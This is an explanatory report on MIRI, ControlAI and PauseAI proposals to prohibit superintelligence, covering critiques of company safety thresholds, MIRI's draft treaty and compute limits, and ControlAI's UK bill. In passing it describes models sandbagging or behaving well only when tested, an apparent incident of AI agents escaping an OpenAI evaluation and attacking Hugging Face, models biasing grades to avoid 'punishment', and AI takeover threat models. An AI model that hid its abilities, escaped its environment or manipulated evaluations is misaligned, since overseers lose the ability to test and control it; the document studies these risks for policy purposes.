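# Proposals by MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI to Prohibit the Development of Superintelligence

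## Why the three groups say risk thresholds cannot be trusted

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to, and three campaigning organisations want governments to forbid the attempt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, spent most of its history on technical AI safety research but now works mainly on policy. It says it aims to persuade major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, worldwide. ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, briefs legislators and helps voters write to them. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* counts more than 125 UK lawmakers as supporters. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that began in 2023, wants to stop the training of the most powerful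 general models until stated conditions are met.

The groups define their target slightly differently. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones", while ControlAI describes AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The difference between ability and power could matter in court, but both groups mean the same kind of system.

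A more common proposal than prohibition is to let development continue up to a threshold of risk, capability or compute. A risk threshold is a stated level of probable harm below which development may go ahead, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe. A capability threshold is a dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or a stop once a model shows it. A compute threshold is a legal line set at a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The three groups' argument applies to risk and capability thresholds. Compute is easier to police because a regulator can count operations before training starts, and MIRI's own draft treaty relies on compute limits.

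### How the companies' thresholds work

AI companies already use capability thresholds in the safety frameworks they write for themselves. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes what these frameworks usually contain. The company lists threats, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It then picks tests for the abilities each threat would require and decides which results would cross the threshold. If a model crosses it, the company strengthens the safeguards or holds the model back. Most frameworks also include some oversight rules, such as telling outsiders the test results.

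Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". Its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows an external or large internal release only after a governance body has accepted a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, for each level the model has reached. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades models "High" or "Critical" in areas such as cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

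In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of early April 2025. They wrote for MIRI's series of signed pieces and gave their own views. They found that no framework stated how much risk the company would accept once its safeguards were in place, or described a process for estimating that risk. The companies therefore use capability thresholds as a substitute for a risk threshold they have never published, and a critic has to challenge both.

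### Nobody can calculate where the danger begins

The basic objection is that a laboratory could cross a critical line without noticing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, made it in TIME in March 2023, after an open letter asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote that the important question was what happens after AI passes human intelligence, and that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when".

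In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), MIRI researchers Barnett and Thiergart argue that safety frameworks assume a model will show a milder, measurable ability long enough before it acquires the dangerous one for testers to react. They see two ways this could fail. The gap may be shorter than the interval between tests, or there may be no gap because a single improvement in training produces both abilities at once. OpenAI's 2023 framework promised new tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled, but Collman and colleagues object that nobody knows whether a 50% increase is already enough to cross a risk threshold.

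The thresholds may also be in the wrong places. Google DeepMind sets its levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and trying to find the minimum set of abilities each path needs. Collman and colleagues doubt that such a minimum exists. Deep practical knowledge of biology might be enough for a model to help engineer a pathogen, but so might a strong general ability to learn new skills, or skill at planning and delegating the work to others. A company that tests only for knowledge of biology could miss the other two abilities.

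One answer is to prepare for a halt now and begin it when the evidence gets stronger. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, takes this position in the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He calls the preparation "building the brakes" and thinks a wiser civilisation would already be using them quite a lot. He does not dispute that a badly timed step could kill everyone, but he disagrees with MIRI about whether to commit to a long halt before the evidence arrives.

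MIRI replies that the evidence may arrive too late to use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that development has to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, merely running it can do harm, so governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require far more intrusive inspection. Meanwhile, specialised chips spread, and states may build secret facilities that do not exist today. These are good reasons to build the ability to halt development before it is needed, and Carlsmith would agree with most of them. But they support an immediate halt only if warnings do come late, which depends partly on how early tests can detect danger.

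### Tests can show what a model can do, not what it cannot

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests give a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or a little more training. Their best example comes from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. A later project gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but tests can underestimate newer models in the same way.

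How much this matters depends on whether the danger comes from people misusing the model or from the model itself. If the worry is a criminal using the model, the testers only need to be better than the criminal at drawing out what it can do, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle. If the worry is misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, the testers have to be better than the model itself, because it might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Developers can try to prevent this by training the model on examples of full performance, but that works only for skills that humans can demonstrate, which excludes superhuman ones. Good behaviour in a test does not establish what the model's goals are either, because a model that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well.

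*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for ControlAI, adds that testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an evaluation at OpenAI and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A rule to test a model before deciding whether to release it assumes that testing is safe, an assumption that is now hard to defend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee.

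A company can still be careful without an upper bound if it treats doubt as a positive result. OpenAI did this in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests on Astra, an unreleased model, it announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" and tightened security without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. The tests gave a warning before release, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that warnings come too late. But this method works only while the company suspects something, so it doesn't protect against a dangerous ability that no one thought to test for or that the model hid.

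### A failure with superintelligence allows no second attempt

Weak tests would matter less if people could learn from their mistakes. Most industries became safe that way. Collman and colleagues point out that cars were mass-produced for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt, and that many people died in that time, but society could survive the losses. Even the worst car crash or bridge collapse does limited harm.

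Yudkowsky argued in TIME that if the first attempt at superintelligence goes wrong, nobody will be alive to make a second. He noted that AI had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea to its abilities in 2023, and thought that making superhuman systems safe, in the minimal sense of not killing literally everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. MIRI separately argues, at length elsewhere, that the first attempt would probably fail. The argument against thresholds depends only on the claim that a mistake could not be corrected afterward, as it can be in aviation, where investigators study the wreckage and adjust a threshold that was slightly wrong.

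Carlsmith accepts that the final failure would be irreversible, but he thinks AI development would pass through a series of stages before that point. At each stage, developers have to work out how to make the next generation of models safe before they build it, and AI systems can do much of that research if given enough time. Scher and colleagues answer that the first systems able to do this research may not solve the problem quickly, and that more capable systems carry more of the risk the research is meant to remove. The early systems might also be misaligned, in which case developers would have to get research they can trust from systems whose goals conflict with theirs.

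The companies have their own version of the staged approach, which they call pacing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We must pace the frontier* in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward stage of training, for two weeks that summer on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It conceded that developing and testing models inside the company carries growing risks, which went further than most earlier frameworks.

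This answers Yudkowsky only to the extent that lessons from a weaker model carry over to a stronger one. Collman and colleagues think they carry over badly, and that experiments on today's systems mostly improve our understanding of the past. If so, a developer could take care at every stage and still be unprepared for the last one. But if they are too pessimistic, each stage is practice for the later ones, which makes the comparison with a single attempt much weaker. This question is unsettled, and it probably divides the two camps more than any other.

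### Those who draw the lines can move them

Even a well-chosen threshold is useless if the company that set it can ignore it. Collman and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which promised in its first framework to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training. None of the other four frameworks included such a promise, and Anthropic later removed it, although it kept its commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety standard. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the company to keep developing a model with the highest risk rating as long as the work enhanced safety or the company could "reasonably assure" itself that continuing was safe.

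Critics also objected to the next version, from April 2025. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins and Saeri (2025) examined what that version demands, encourages, allows or refuses. They found that it encourages the release of systems with "Medium" capabilities for unintentionally enabling severe harm, which OpenAI defines as more than 1,000 deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. They also found that it allows the chief executive to release systems with even more dangerous capabilities.

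Events in August 2026 put the same framework under strain. On 7 August OpenAI issued its statement about Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Ten days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible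 for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree over whether this amounts to disbanding the team.

Bilge reads the episode as proof that the threshold failed, since by ControlAI's account OpenAI's framework calls for a halt in development when a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that level. It then paused partially, announced that it would revise the framework, and released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after the first statement, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The threshold did delay OpenAI and cost it money, and by OpenAI's estimate monitoring alone used roughly a fifth of the computing power being monitored. The threshold seems to have had a real effect, but OpenAI alone decided how large that effect would be.

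*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty under which public institutes, rather than companies, would decide whether a risk is acceptable. Development above a compute threshold would come under strict oversight, with audits of the models and of the developers' information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten agree with the three groups that companies should not police themselves and that some risks are too high to run. Unlike the three groups, they trust public institutes to recognise an unacceptable risk in time, though the institutes would have to rely on the same imperfect tests.

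Carlsmith also wants an outside judge. He thinks a private company whose mistake could kill every living human should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that going ahead should be illegal until a neutral third party certifies it. This rule would be much stricter than any that companies face today. If no developer could meet the standard, it would amount to a prohibition. MIRI expects that none could, while Carlsmith leaves the question open.

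### The estimated risk is far above what other industries accept

The last part of the case concerns estimates of the risk. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that accepting even this would be "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". They cite Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and a 20% estimate from Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive. In September 2026 Axios quoted a speaker who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* identifies the speaker as an Anthropic safety researcher.

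Some of these people were estimating the chance of extinction and others the chance of any civilisational catastrophe, and only a few gave a date. Scher and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at the leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. That is a startling share, but most respondents gave a lower figure or none. Ten percent is a common answer among people who worry about the subject, and treating it as a measurement would be a mistake.

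For comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks, per reactor per year, of 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, or a thousand times the benchmark for a large release. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the world has about 400 reactors. If each just met the benchmark, the chance of a large release somewhere would be about 0.4% a year, which is not far below 1%. Most of the difference is therefore in severity, since a large release can ruin a region but extinction would kill everyone.

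A risk threshold also has a problem with repetition. As an illustration, suppose that a regulator accepts a 1% risk of catastrophe from each new model and that developers build ten in succession. The chance of getting through any one of them is 0.99. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, so the cumulative risk is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096, or about 9.6%.

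If five companies each built ten models, and each model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 39%. To keep the total for ten models at 1 in 10,000, the regulator would have to hold each one to about 1 in 100,000, and no existing test could establish a figure that small. These figures assume that the models' risks are independent. If all the models shared one hidden flaw that was either fatal or harmless, surviving the first few would be evidence that the rest were safe, and the total risk would be lower. Even so, a regulator would need to limit the risk of the whole series rather than the risk of each model.

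Carlsmith gives a reason to think that governments cannot decide whether to stop from a risk estimate alone, such as 10%. A country might believe that the probability of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is certain to rush ahead, rushing is the safer choice for that country, although a 50% risk is far too high by any nuclear standard. But if both countries could hold back, and doing so would cut the eventual risk to 10%, rushing would add 40 percentage points. Restraint would then be the better choice, as long as the rival also held back. A country's best choice therefore depends on how the risk of building compares with the risk of not building, which in turn depends on what other countries do.

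Carlsmith argues that restraint has its own dangers. An international regime strong enough to enforce a halt could concentrate power, and a badly designed one could let authoritarian governments take the lead. He allows that these dangers might one day outweigh the benefit of a halt even while a serious risk of misalignment remains, which no defender of a fixed risk threshold could accept. He also rejects the advice that safety researchers should drop technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint. Scher and colleagues agree with him at least about rivals. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so the halt they propose has to cover every country.

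## MIRI: the book and the draft international agreement

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Two months later, MIRI's Technical Governance Team released a draft international agreement that would enforce a halt. The team says that a 10% chance of everyone dying is reason enough to stop, so someone could reject the book's much stronger claim and still support the agreement.

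### The argument of the book

Engineers build a modern AI by running an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Scher and colleagues point out that if the system then misbehaves, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in the weights that goes with a particular input or output, but nobody can set the weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal.

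Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who looked for energy-rich food, and it left their descendants with a taste for sweetness. That taste no longer reliably leads people to energy, because they can satisfy it with sweeteners that contain almost none. Rob Bensinger of MIRI makes the same point without evolution in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He thinks training produces a mess of conflicting drives that happen to balance out as good performance, and that developers mostly patch the symptoms, with some patches failing as soon as a user switches to Portuguese.

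A superintelligence would have far more options than any system its makers had tested, and the outcome it preferred might not include people. Scher and colleagues describe two ways this could end in human extinction. The AI might kill humans deliberately, to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

Bensinger argues that testing the system as it grows would not solve this. He imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Every test of the general's loyalty takes place while a coup would fail, so the tests don't reliably show what the general will do once a coup would succeed.

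### The critics and MIRI's replies

Some reviewers doubt that a capable AI must want anything. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* makes this its central objection, although its author later conceded that an Anthropic experiment suggests AIs might be starting to want things. In the experiment, models graded transcripts. When told that a bad grade would get the transcript's author "punished", they gave good grades about 74% of the time, compared with 3% when a good grade would lead to the punishment. The models acted as if they cared about the result, but this is still far from the lasting goals the book describes.

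Transformer's *Book Review* objects that humans keep monkeys around even though getting rid of them might suit us better. This is a fair challenge to the last step of the argument, since indifference does not always lead to extermination. But humans who had built one superintelligence could build a rival to it, a threat that monkeys don't pose to us. The comparison also depends on some humans caring about monkeys, and whether an AI would care about us is the point in dispute.

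Other critics think Yudkowsky and Soares claim more than they prove. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds the book more accessible than their earlier writing but less coherent, with premises they do not fully explain. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris complains in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that they switch between two claims. He has some sympathy with the first, that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's. The second is the book's title, which omits the condition about techniques.

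The philosopher Will MacAskill has the most developed alternative. Like Carlsmith, he expects people to use each generation of AI to help align the next. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1% to 10% and favours many smaller measures, including ways to slow AI development when it starts to accelerate itself.

Bensinger shares Scher and colleagues' doubts about such assistants and expects almost nothing from them. He argues that an AI too limited to notice that its goals differ from ours is probably also too limited to solve the alignment problem. MacAskill replied that if today's alignment work is merely insufficient, as MIRI says, then someone has to explain how we can know it will stay insufficient even with AI help and more time. Bensinger calls his view a "basic guess", so MacAskill seems right that the book's near-certainty goes beyond the evidence. But even a 1% to 10% risk of losing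 control of the world is not reassuring.

They also disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for this. Bensinger notes that in 2018 Paul Christiano, the researcher who did most to popularise the idea of gradual progress, put a 30% chance on a sudden jump. Christiano later said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he did.

MacAskill also worries about the book's political effects. He once tried to persuade a donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered that a dumb idea, and was annoyed to hear about it. Bensinger replies that unpopular proposals often stop being unpopular once people start arguing for them. He also admits that he misread MacAskill as telling governments to sit back.

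### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, bears directly on the book's second step. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though advising someone else is a very different task from facing the dilemma. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. These results are evidence against the idea that training only produces superficial fixes.

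In the same experiments, training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was more pessimistic about the field as a whole. In *Interpretability team priorities update* he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

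These findings suggest that the method of training matters a great deal and that developers do not yet know how to get good results reliably. This weighs against the view that alignment is hopeless with present methods, and weighs more heavily against relying on alignment soon. Neither study could test a model that, like Bensinger's general, had a real chance of taking power.

### Who would run the agreement

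MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that members of the US House and Senate asked MIRI what legislation would help, and warns that "we are not policy experts". MIRI put a first draft on the book's website. The November 2025 version, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

The draft agreement would start with the United States and China as the first members of an Executive Council. The council would oversee a Coalition Technical Body that sets detailed rules and coordinates inspections. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council might later admit some of them as council members. The council would make all its decisions by consensus, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions.

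The first draft, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a structure closer to that of the United Nations. A new International Superintelligence Agency would have done the verification itself, under a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The council would have decided most matters by majority. The later version leaves most verification to American and Chinese intelligence services, on the reasonable assumption that neither country would trust anyone else to do it.

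This makes the agreement easier for the two powers to accept, but also weakens it. A challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspicious site, now needs consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. In the first draft, a majority of the council could order one. Either country could also block a finding that it had broken the rules.

### The compute limits

The agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs advance approval, and the developer has to hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be present and approve in writing before the run starts. They check that the run uses only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause it later if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. The technical body can also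 make exceptions for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations, even above 10^24.

These limits are well below the compute used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models over the maximum by the middle of 2025. People could keep using these models, because nobody can recall weights that are already public, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

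The agreement also requires owners to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and to keep it in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip made for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit. If the chips do useful work half the time, an unregistered cluster of 16 can perform

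16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval needed above this | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 | Limit on further training of older models | 73 days |
| 10^24 | Limit on any training run | 2 years |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1, over the limit | 8 years |

At 16-bit precision, each of these would take twice as long. Two years is a long time to run a secret project for a model weaker than DeepSeek-R1, so the cluster limit fits the main ban well. It fits the limit on older models less well, because a group with 16 unregistered chips could take a powerful public model and reach that limit in ten weeks.

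Several hidden clusters working together would be a bigger problem. Ten of them would cost about $5 million and could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days, if they could share the work efficiently. This would be illegal because the agreement counts linked chips as a single cluster. The agreement also bans research that would make such distributed training easier.

### Why MIRI uses a threshold after all

MIRI's draft agreement sets a numerical limit on training compute, even though MIRI distrusts thresholds for risk and capability. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but they are known only after training, when it may be too late. Compute is known in advance, and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips.

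The agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP differs from a company's safety threshold because a developer cannot get permission to exceed it by showing good test results, unless the technical body has made an exception. MIRI set the limit low because it doesn't know where the danger starts, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff.

Still, even a low limit relies on a judgement about safety. Anyone may train a model below 10^22 FLOP without asking permission, which assumes that such a model cannot be dangerous. MIRI admits that it would be "taking a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. Dozens of larger models exist and none is a superintelligence, which is decent evidence that MIRI is right. But those models were trained with older methods, and better methods produce more capable models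 with the same compute.

### Better algorithms weaken the limit

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. By that estimate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would achieve as much as a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, which is the amount DeepSeek-R1 used. After five years, a 10^24 FLOP run would achieve as much as a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in the starting year. MIRI thinks the recent trend is faster than this.

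The cluster limit would have to shrink at the same rate. After four years, it would fall from 16 H100s to 0.2 of an H100. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

They therefore also propose to restrict research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the design of better AI chips. A division of the technical body would classify such research as banned or allowed under monitoring. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, and protect whistleblowers. The first draft went further and restricted any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, as well as all research into AI beyond machine learning. The later draft exempts work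 on particular applications, such as drug discovery.

This is probably the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. But they concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress, and another such discovery might come with little warning.

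The technical body's director could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The consensus rule lets either power block changes that would loosen the agreement, but also changes that would tighten it.

### Finding the chips and watching them

Each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters and move them into declared facilities. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. This is feasible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

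Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Limiting the speed of connections between chips would also help, since training needs much faster links than running a finished model. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

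Larger sites are easier to detect. Scher and colleagues say that a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. MIRI says that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The agreement could probably stop a large secret project, but small ones would be a constant concern.

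Checking that existing models are not doing forbidden research is harder than detecting a new training run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought such checks mattered less because existing AIs did not obviously seem capable of speeding up progress toward superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an agreement signed now would probably need the closer monitoring of everyday AI use that Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

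### Enforcement against countries that stay out

Countries outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to state its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat ended.

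The council would review an attack only afterwards, so a single government could decide that the evidence justified one. Members promise not to retaliate against justified attacks, but a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise and might treat a strike on a data centre as an act of war. Scher and colleagues answer that governments that understood the danger would attack anyway, and that clear rules make misjudgements less likely. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment.

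### The costs and the way out

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, cost industry and investors money, and end the American lead. They also concede that inspections might expose secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They reply that the present course is worse for liberty, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good reply if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the world would live with the harms of surveillance for much longer before seeing any benefit.

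They do not expect governments to accept all this at once. In their scenario, the United States and China first promise not to begin AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips. They then set up direct lines of communication, notify each other of large training runs, and test ways to verify limits before committing to them. In its first draft, MIRI advised against starting with smaller steps because it feared the situation would not become much clearer in time. The staged version is more realistic politically, but the compute limits become less effective with every year it takes.

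Researchers who would rather build more capable AI slowly, under supervision, object that the agreement doesn't make clear how the halt would end. The halt could last for decades, and it would slow the safety research that might end it, because researchers learn a lot from experiments on capable models. Scher and colleagues do list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions: a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring.

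The agreement doesn't specify how to determine whether these conditions have been met. It sets no test for the consensus and doesn't specify whose opinion counts. During the halt, scientists could still study existing models and train them a little further, and the technical body could permit larger experiments for safety evaluations. The council would have to agree unanimously to end the halt, so either the United States or China could prolong it indefinitely, even if the other was convinced that the problem had been solved.

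## ControlAI: A Narrow Path and the UK bill

MIRI's agreement depends on the United States and China acting together, but ControlAI thinks a smaller country can begin alone by banning superintelligence within its borders and using the ban to press for a treaty. ControlAI published a general plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024, and in 2026 it turned much of the plan's first phase into a draft law for the United Kingdom. A Labour MP introduced the bill that September. The government opposes it and it will almost certainly fail, but its clauses show how a ban on superintelligence could be written into criminal law.

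### The three phases of the plan

*A Narrow Path* builds on a treaty that Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, drafted with Akash Wasil in 2023. The treaty's main provision was a global compute cap, a ban on training any AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute. *A Narrow Path* adds bans on particular kinds of AI and divides the work into three phases.

A Narrow Path proposes that countries immediately adopt the laws and institutions in its Phase 0, called Safety, to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The laws would prohibit building AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the environment it runs in, and AI whose abilities its developer cannot bound in advance. They would also keep the general ability of AI systems below the superhuman level. National regulators would enforce these rules by licensing large training runs, large data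 centres and new uses of powerful models.

As soon as A Narrow Path came out, one reader objected that its ban on AI improving AI would prevent few extra dangers and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. The reply was that the ban covers only "found systems", the plan's term for software produced by mathematical optimisation, such as language models, and not programs that people write by hand. The ban therefore exempts most ordinary software but still applies to the leading AI companies, whose models are all found systems.

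The ban on AI that can break out would have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The ban on unbounded AI may be stricter, because a developer would have to show beforehand which abilities a system will not have. Engineers can do something like this for a bridge, but if Barnett and Thiergart are right about the limits of testing, no general-purpose language model could get a licence based on its test results, and developers would be left with narrow systems built for one job. Miotti, who discusses the benefits of narrow AI in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, would probably accept that outcome.

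If algorithms kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, over the twenty years of Phase 0. The trend will probably not last that long, but even much slower progress would make a fixed compute limit useless well before Phase 0 ends. This makes the ban on AI improving AI more important to the plan, although human researchers could still find better algorithms on their own.

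In June 2025 Apart Research ran a competition to find weaknesses in the plan. One entry, *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), recommended changes but said even these would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A reviewer agreed that models might deliberately do badly on tests and that countries had little incentive to join the treaty system in Phase 0.

Phase 1, Stability, is meant to keep the bans from collapsing when countries compete or someone breaks the rules. An International AI Safety Commission would oversee a treaty, a tribunal would settle disputes, and countries would pool advanced research in a joint laboratory called GUARD. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would work out how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could eventually build much more powerful AI and keep control of it.

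### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has 42 clauses. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill carries over some parts of Phase 0 more fully than others.

| *A Narrow Path* | Draft UK bill |
|---|---|
| No AI that improves AI | Automated AI research is a crime (clauses 6 and 14) |
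| No AI that can break out | Developers must avoid improving a model's ability to hack (clauses 5 and 13) |
| No AI with unbounded abilities | No direct equivalent |
| Licences and a limit on general ability | Large suppliers of compute keep records of their customers (clause 12), but there are no licences and no compute limit |
| International treaty | The government must seek one (clause 32) |

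Clause 3 defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention the system's intelligence, so a court would have to decide what the system could do to the state rather than whether it was cleverer than a human at every task. Assessing threats to the state is closer to what national security law already deals with.

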